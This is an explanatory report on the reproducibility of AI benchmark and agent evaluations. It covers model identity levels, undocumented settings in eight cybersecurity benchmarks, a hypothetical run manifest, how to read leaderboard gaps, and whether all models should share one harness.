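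The network, a group of nine countries and the EU, published voluntary advice for outside evaluators in July 2026. The document recommends keeping full logs of the model's and the judge's replies, and recording the model version, provider, code version, prompts and settings. It also warns that batching can change answers at temperature zero and that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state. But it doesn't recommend recording cache settings, quotas, the number of simultaneous trials or the method of resetting environments. It doesn't cover agents, which leave most of the state that needs resetting, and instead refers readers to other work, including METR's example protocol and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

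The American guidance is also voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft set of practices for evaluating language models and agents. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The international network's July document still cites that first draft.

### Three levels of model identity

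Zhu and Zhang propose that every evaluation state how precisely it identifies the model, alongside the temperature and seed. The highest of their three levels uses a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file's contents and changes if they change.

| Level | What the evaluator can identify | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's name | How the endpoint behaved during the run |
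| L1 | A version or deployment that the provider has fixed | The weights stayed the same, but answers may still vary |
| L2 | A hash of the weights on the evaluator's own server, batch-invariant kernels, the type of hardware and the software version | Answers should repeat much more often on a quiet server, but the evaluator has to test this |

The boundary between L0 and L1 is unclear. Zhu and Zhang place their own judge at L0, even though its name included a date. An evaluator who claims L1 should therefore cite the provider's statement that the name fixes the weights. The evaluator should also report a level for the judge, because the tested model may run locally while a hosted model grades its answers.

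Their checklist has 24 items. Eight require only logging, such as the model name in every reply, the fingerprint values from the run, and whether the provider applied each important setting. Seven need a pilot to measure how much repeated answers vary and how close the answers being compared are. The other nine require disclosure, such as a list of every excluded run with the reason. An evaluator who can't complete an item should mark it "unmeasured".

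Zhu and Zhang's list of excluded runs shows why this is worth doing. On one day, two copies of their program wrote to the same folder. A test window meant for 100 requests received 285, and 21 requests had conflicting results, so they discarded the day and repeated it. In another run, the setting that should have turned off the judge's reasoning never reached the provider, and all 100 replies hit the token limit. The stored hash covered the settings their program had passed to a software library, not the request the library sent. Evaluators should log the request as it leaves the machine.

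The checklist suits a judge that answers single requests. It has no items for caches, simultaneous requests, sandboxes or agent memory, so anyone evaluating agents has to add them.

### Missing settings in eight cybersecurity benchmarks

Many benchmarks don't document even the visible settings. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, compared the documentation of eight cybersecurity benchmarks with their released code, checking nine settings for each. The documentation matched the code for 28 of the 72 settings and left 36 undefined. For the other eight, it contradicted the code or relied on code that was inconsistent or missing.

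| Setting | Specified and matching | Undefined | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Chat formatting | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Maximum answer length | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Text that stops the answer | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Method for finding the answer in a reply | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Scoring rule | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Which replies count in the total | 1 | 7 | 0 |
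| Method for combining scores | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Seven of the eight benchmarks don't define which answers count in the total, and this choice alone can determine a score. On one task, the software could read only two of the 1,000 answers from Google's Gemma 4, and both were correct. The benchmark's rule excluded the unreadable answers, so the model scored 100%, but it would have scored 0.2% if they had been counted as wrong.

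A length limit caused a similar failure on SecEval, which allows five tokens per answer. The service that hosted GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The grader treated the error messages as answers, and a few happened to contain the right letters, which produced a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the same model scored 81.4%.

Berriche and colleagues then built a harness that standardizes the nine settings wherever a benchmark's purpose allows, and reran ten models. The scores below are averages over those models. The last column gives Spearman's correlation between the two rankings.

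| Benchmark | Original score | Standardized score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | 68.8% | 83.0% | −0.47 |
| SecEval | 39.3% | 71.4% | 0.03 |
| SECURE | 72.7% | 88.2% | 0.65 |
| CTI-Bench | 45.7% | 47.0% | 0.64 |
| AthenaBench | 48.0% | 58.3% | 0.42 |
| CyberMetric | 59.4% | 92.3% | 0.73 |
| RedSage-Bench | 75.2% | 84.6% | 0.71 |
| SecBench | 59.8% | 81.9% | 0.50 |

Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. These moves kept the same direction in at least 97.7% of resampled question sets, so the choice of questions doesn't explain them. But the researchers didn't collect repeated answers from the models, so they can't show how much ordinary variation between runs contributed to the moves.

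MMLU-CS had the most complete documentation, with only one undefined setting, yet its ranking of models changed the most. The original method compares the probabilities of the answer letters, while the standardized one grades a written answer. Documenting a method lets others repeat it, but a different reasonable method may still rank the models differently. Berriche and colleagues therefore call their harness a diagnostic tool, not a universally correct evaluator.

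A benchmark could specify all nine settings and still leave out hidden shared state, such as the server's load, its caches and the condition of the sandboxes.

### A manifest for an invented run

The manifest below describes a hypothetical test of a coding agent. An evaluator would store it as a machine-readable file alongside the logs, with full hashes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 250 software repairs, version 1.2, hash `51d8…` |
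| Harness | Version 3.4.1, code commit `7be1c09`, with all prompts saved |
| Dates | 14–17 September 2026, with start and end times for every trial |
| Model | Example-70B, weights hash `9f2c…`, level L2 |
| Serving | vLLM 0.11.0 in batch-invariant mode, BF16, four H100 GPUs, driver version saved, no other users |
| Generation | Temperature 0.7, a different seed for each trial, at most 16,000 tokens per reply |
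| Prefix cache | On, with a server restart each morning and hit rates from the server's log |
| Response cache and stored grades | Off |
| Concurrency | 40 trials at once, ten on each of four hosts |
| Quotas | None for the model. Two million tokens a minute for the judge, with 14 refused requests, all successful on retry |
| Time limits | 60 minutes of working time and three hours of clock time. 21 trials reached a limit, and the harness graded them as they stood |
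| Memory limits | 8 GB guaranteed, hard limit of 24 GB, highest measured use 19 GB |
| Retry rule | Fixed before the run: one new trial if the server or container fails while the agent is within its limits |
| Infrastructure errors | 18 first attempts. 14 finished on retry, with 8 passes, and 4 have no result |
| Sandbox image | Hash `c41a…`, no git history after the starting commit |
| Reset | New container, database and accounts for each trial. The starting state matched the clean record in all 1,018 starts |
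| Agent memory | Off |
| Retrieval | Frozen collection of two million documentation pages and its saved index. Package store with fixed versions. Both from 1 August 2026 |
| Judge | `example-judge-2026-06-12`, level L1, temperature zero, rubric 2.3. Regrading 200 saved answers changed 3 verdicts |
| Trials per task | Four, one each day, in a new random order |
| Score | 592 passes in 996 graded trials, or 59.4%. Standard error of 2.5 points, with trials grouped by task |
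| Marker test | Markers in six places, none found from another trial |
| Replay test | 100 requests at temperature zero. No replies changed on a quiet server, and two changed under load |
| Order test | 60 tasks repeated in reverse order. Five went from pass to fail and seven from fail to pass (p = 0.77) |

A reader can use these entries to check how much the evaluator's choices matter. The score is 59.2% if the four missing trials count as failures and 59.6% if they count as passes. A reader who distrusts the retry rule can count all 18 interrupted first attempts as failures, which removes the eight passes on retry and leaves 584 out of 1,000, or 58.4%.

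Two replies changed under load, so the evaluator can't claim that someone else could regenerate every transcript exactly. The order test found no sign that earlier tasks affected later ones, but with only 60 tasks it could have missed a small effect.

For a hosted model, the evaluator would have to write "unknown" for the weights hash, the precision, the engine and the other customers' traffic. Reporting the results of repeated probes, and the model name and cached-token count from every reply, can partly make up for this missing information. The cached-token counts are worth the small effort of recording them because a reused prefix can change what an agent writes.

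The International Network leaves open which records an evaluator with few resources should prioritize. Versions, dates, resource limits and error counts are a sensible start, because the harness usually already has them and nobody can reconstruct them later.

### What can stand in for private details

Evaluators have good reason to keep some tasks private, since published answers can end up in training data and search results. Without revealing the contents, they can publish a hash of the task file at the time of the run. If they release the file later, anyone can confirm that the tasks haven't changed, though the hash doesn't show whether the tasks were any good. Evaluators should add a secret random string before calculating the hash, because otherwise someone could test a guess about a short or predictable file by hashing the guess.

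An independent auditor can judge a reported score by reading the tasks, logs and server settings in confidence, though readers still have to trust the auditor. The auditor then publishes a list of which manifest entries they checked and which they accepted on the evaluator's word.

A neutral body can also run the private test. The PYMNTS news report *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a voluntary programme in which NIST tests submitted models on data that their developers can't see. NIST warns against reading too much into the early results because the first version has few datasets.

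Released transcripts let outsiders repeat the grading without calling the model. Berriche and colleagues point out that saved answers are enough to test a new scoring rule or a new way of counting unreadable replies, but changing the prompt requires new answers. However, transcripts often reveal the tasks. When Berriche and colleagues submit results to Every Eval Ever, a common format and public repository for evaluation results, they withhold the questions and export only total scores and pipeline settings. Zhu and Zhang publish some files and list the restricted ones by hash. Evaluators can also release full transcripts for tasks they have retired.

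Providers may refuse to disclose their hardware, precision or routing. They could still state in writing whether they changed the deployment between two dates, and evaluators could publish replay results from the same period. Together, these would give readers some evidence of whether the endpoint was stable, without revealing its configuration.

### Reading a score with an incomplete record

Suppose a leaderboard gives coding agent A a score of 61% and agent B 57%, each from one run of the same 500 tasks. It names the harness but gives no memory limits, error counts or dates. A reader could take these steps:

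1. Decide what the score has to support. Choosing between A and B requires matching conditions. A claim that A can do 61% of such work also requires correct grading and clean sandboxes. A safety claim requires the number of missing trials.

2. Check that both agents faced the same version of the tasks, harness and grader. If they didn't, treat the scores as results from different tests.

3. Try plausible values for the missing error counts. In Anthropic's memory experiment, 5.8% of trials ended in infrastructure errors under the strictest limits. If B lost that many trials and the evaluator counted them as failures, B's score without the errors could be as high as 62.8%, which is above A's.

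4. Estimate the effect of chance. With the 1.5-point standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues found for some coding agents, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a 4-point gap is only 1.9 times the usual variation.

5. Find out when the runs took place and look for provider faults on those dates. If the evaluator recorded only a model name, the score describes that endpoint at that time.

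6. Ask for the missing records, or rerun a sample. The international network suggests comparing a small run with published scores to detect a badly served model. With 50 tasks and a pass rate near 60%, the standard error is about 7 points, so this check finds only large faults. The published score may also come from a faulty setup.

In this example, the record suggests that A is better but isn't strong enough to settle a close decision. A reader making a high-stakes choice should ask for repeated runs under matched limits.

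A quicker first check is Anthropic's advice to doubt agentic leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. Anthropic notes that ordinary confidence intervals already span 1 to 2 points, before counting any effect of machine resources.

A gap above 3 points can still be unreliable, since removing the resource limits changed Anthropic's score by more than that. The allowance for chance is also too small for many published results, since a single run of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points when the pass rate is near 60%. Extra memory mattered much less on SWE-bench, so the 3-point rule may be too cautious there if memory is the only difference.

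The experiment varied machine resources but not web pages, judges or leftover files, so the 3-point figure doesn't account for everything missing from a record. It also doesn't apply to safety limits, where a single point may decide the result. A gap below 3 points can still be real if the evaluators matched their setups and ran enough trials.

### Should every model use the same harness?

*The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026, a different group from Zhu and Zhang) argues for one common harness. If model A runs in a harness that repairs a misplaced comma in a tool call, and model B runs in one that treats it as a failure, the scores don't show which model is better. Prompts can differ just as much. One benchmark's instructions are about 200 words long, while those in smolagents, a general-purpose agent harness, are about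 2,000 and include worked examples and a planning procedure.

Under their proposal, a shared standard would fix how a harness builds prompts, stores the conversation, reads tool calls and resets environments, but benchmark designers would still choose the tasks and tools. The standard would have numbered versions, and nobody would directly compare scores from different versions. They compare this to graphics card reviews, where reviewers test every card in the same computer. They also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which has already moved several benchmarks to a shared harness based on smolagents.

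A common harness makes it easier to find out why two scores differ, but it may be unfair to some models. The International Network notes that a model's score with a poorly suited prompt is weak evidence of what it could do with a better one. The Network recommends grading every model the same way, but choosing how far to standardize prompts and settings based on the purpose of the test.

Zhu and colleagues partly concede this point when they reject commercial agents such as Claude Code as a common harness. They say companies design these products around their own models and sometimes train the models to work with them, which would put other companies' models at a disadvantage. But a model trained for its maker's harness could also be at a disadvantage in smolagents. GPT-5.4, for example, did worse in Terminal-Bench's own harness than in OpenAI's under the standard time limits.

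One proposal is that developers of complete agent products should keep improving their harnesses, while comparisons between models should hold the harness fixed. Its proponents accept that controlled environments are less realistic. Holding the harness fixed is reasonable for finding out which model works best in that harness, but it doesn't show that the same ranking would hold in another.

If laboratories all used a single harness, its faults would also affect every score. If the harness's reset left a file behind, laboratories could reproduce each other's results and all be wrong. Running some tasks in a second, independently written harness would help expose such a fault.

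A common harness would not remove the effects of shared servers. Zhu and colleagues want to report response time as part of a model's ability, along with accuracy, number of steps and token cost. On a hosted endpoint, response time depends partly on other customers' traffic, so including it could make the result depend on hidden shared state.

Evaluators can report two scores for each model, one from a harness common to all models and one from the best harness available for that model. Both should use the same tasks, resource limits and graders. The common harness gives the fairer test of how changing only the model affects the score. For a dangerous capability, the score from the best harness matters more, because a low score in an unsuitable harness could make a capable model look safe.
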